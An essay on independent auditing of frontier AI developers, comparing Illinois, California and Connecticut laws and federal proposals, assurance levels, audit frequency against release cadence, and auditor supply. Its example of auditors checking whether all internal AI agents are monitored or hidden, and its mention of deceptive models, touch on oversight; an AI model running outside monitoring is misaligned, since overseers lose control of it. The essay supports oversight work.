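Suppose two developers study the same danger, and one estimates the yearly risk of disaster at 1 in 100 while the other estimates it at 1 in 10,000. Both could claim to use state-of-the-art methods, and an evaluator would have no agreed standard for deciding which was wrong. The American laws have a similar problem. Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which exist for company accounts but hardly at all for AI safety. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to follow industry standards only where suitable ones are available.

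### Connecticut and the federal proposals

Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that lets the state choose up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) for a pilot programme, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The IVOs will assess AI systems against the state's standards. Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for them.

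The federal FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would go further than any of the state laws. Kalkar and colleagues still list it as a proposal in a paper written after California's laws passed in September. It would require large developers to be assessed every six months by independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed by the Commerce Department. A separate draft would give most of the licensing to CAISI, the department's testing centre, which would need more money and steadier leadership than it has had.

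If Congress passed a law of this kind, developers might not need two sets of audits. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal rules on audits and incident reports are at least substantially equivalent.

### How much confidence these audits can give

The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much an auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the highest level anyone had achieved as of January 2026, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system. An AAL-2 auditor would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the company. An AAL-3 auditor would make still fewer assumptions. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

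If a developer claims to monitor all its internal AI agents, an AAL-1 auditor might read the company's description of the monitors and test one of them. An AAL-2 auditor could also examine logs and ask staff whether any agents ran outside the monitored systems. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would need to show that the company wasn't hiding unmonitored agents.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the frontier. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no law could sensibly require them now.

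An Illinois audit could reach AAL-2 if the auditor got broad access, because the law covers the company's internal controls as well as its models. It could fall short of AAL-1 if the auditor only compared documents with other documents. In California, the level would depend on what the developer and the IVO agreed. The outside testing in the EU Code fits AAL-1 best because it focuses on a particular model, although a signatory could allow more. None of these texts uses the scale, but an auditor could state the level in its report and explain the choice. Readers could then tell a thorough audit from a superficial one that met the same legal requirement.

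### About 13 releases between two audits

Anthropic released or announced models on 9 June, 24 July, 1 September, 22 September and 28 September 2026, an average of just under 28 days apart. At that rate, about 13 releases would fall between two annual audits. This is a rough estimate because it uses less than four months of data, during which the gaps shrank from 45 days to 6. Even with 45 days between releases, there would be about eight a year.

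AEF-1 says that an evaluator often needs at least 20 business days per model. At that rate, evaluating 13 models from one developer would take 260 business days, or nearly every weekday in a year. Assessments every six months under the FRONTIER AI Act would still leave six or seven releases between one and the next.

An audit of the company can cover all these releases without testing each model again. The auditor could trace a few of them through the company's records. For the models of 22 and 28 September, it could check whether Anthropic ran the tests its framework required on both, who reviewed the results, and whether anyone objected. If staff reused results from the first model to approve the second, the auditor could ask how they knew the models were similar enough. Illinois requires each framework to explain when a change to a model is large enough to need new disclosures, so the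 auditor would have a written rule to apply.

Anthropic might have replaced both models by the time the auditor found a fault. The finding would still be useful, because the next model would go through the same process. A company that had skipped a review in September under pressure to release might skip another in December.

An audit of a company can't show that a model it releases the following month is safe. Customers might rely on a clean report for most of a year while a dozen new models come out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. For example, a finding that all internal agents were monitored could expire when the developer moved them to a new computing platform.

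Illinois doesn't require any of this. However, covered developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Officials could use these summaries to spot a new danger between audits. But the developers write the summaries themselves, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

### Whether there are enough qualified auditors

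A common objection to compulsory audits is that too few people can do them. If every developer suddenly needed an auditor, the few hundred specialists would be overworked, and less qualified firms would take the remaining contracts. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

Audits under the Illinois law would take fewer people than this suggests, because the law covers only very large developers. If ten companies qualified and each audit took ten people three months, the total work would equal that of 25 people for a year. A few hundred specialists could probably manage that alongside their other commitments.

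Audit teams will have more trouble ensuring that their specialists are independent than finding enough of them. A good team needs people who understand hacking, biology, deceptive models and corporate governance, and many of these people have worked for the developers or hope to. Illinois makes this easier by letting auditors contract outside experts, so an accountancy firm could examine a developer's internal controls while METR or SecureBio handled the technical questions. The accountants would still need to understand the experts' findings well enough to sign the report.

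A legal requirement should also increase the supply of auditors. Few firms will train auditors for customers who may never appear, but the Illinois law creates customers from 2028. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with separate endorsements for different specialities, so that a firm qualified in cybersecurity couldn't present itself as an expert on biological weapons. California's criteria for IVOs could serve part of this purpose, but they may appear only as the first Illinois audits fall due, and the registry of auditors can open as late as 2029.

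The shortage is a good reason to start with a few companies and to check the quality of the first audits carefully, but not to wait, because the developers most likely to need an audit are the least likely to volunteer for one.

### Ordinary uses of AI

Another objection, from Kalkar and colleagues, is that American laws and bills on independent evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks from a few large developers, while most people encounter AI in products that other companies have built or adopted. A model that never helps anyone make a weapon could still reject job applicants unfairly or give a hospital bad advice about patients, and an Illinois audit wouldn't cover either problem.

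They want each evaluation to cover a particular use and to state clearly who is affected, what data is involved and which decisions humans still make. The same model might need an independent evaluation when an employer uses it to screen applicants but not when the employer uses it to draft emails. A good result in one hospital wouldn't automatically apply to another with different patients or procedures.

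This objection applies well to Illinois, but less well to California. SB 813 defines IVOs as assessors of any AI system or model, and AB 1405 covers audits under state law generally, so both could apply to hiring software or a medical chatbot. However, California does not require anyone to commission the evaluation.

Supporters of the narrower approach can reply that other laws already deal with many everyday harms. An employer that discriminates is generally breaking the law whether or not it uses AI, and a medical device regulator knows more about hospitals than an expert on rogue agents does. Kalkar and colleagues partly agree, saying that developers' own tests or existing industry rules will sometimes be enough. They would require evaluation only for uses where the possible harm is severe or hard to undo, or where existing regulators can't assess the system.

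The reply works less well when the regulator or the business using the model can't get the information it needs. A hospital can test how a chatbot answers its patients' questions, but it usually can't find out how the developer trained the model or whether an update has changed its behaviour. Adding hospitals and employers to a developer's annual audit wouldn't solve this, because the auditor would have to consider thousands of uses. A better remedy would be to require businesses to evaluate their own high-risk uses and give their evaluators a right to the relevant information from the developer. None of the three American laws provides that right.
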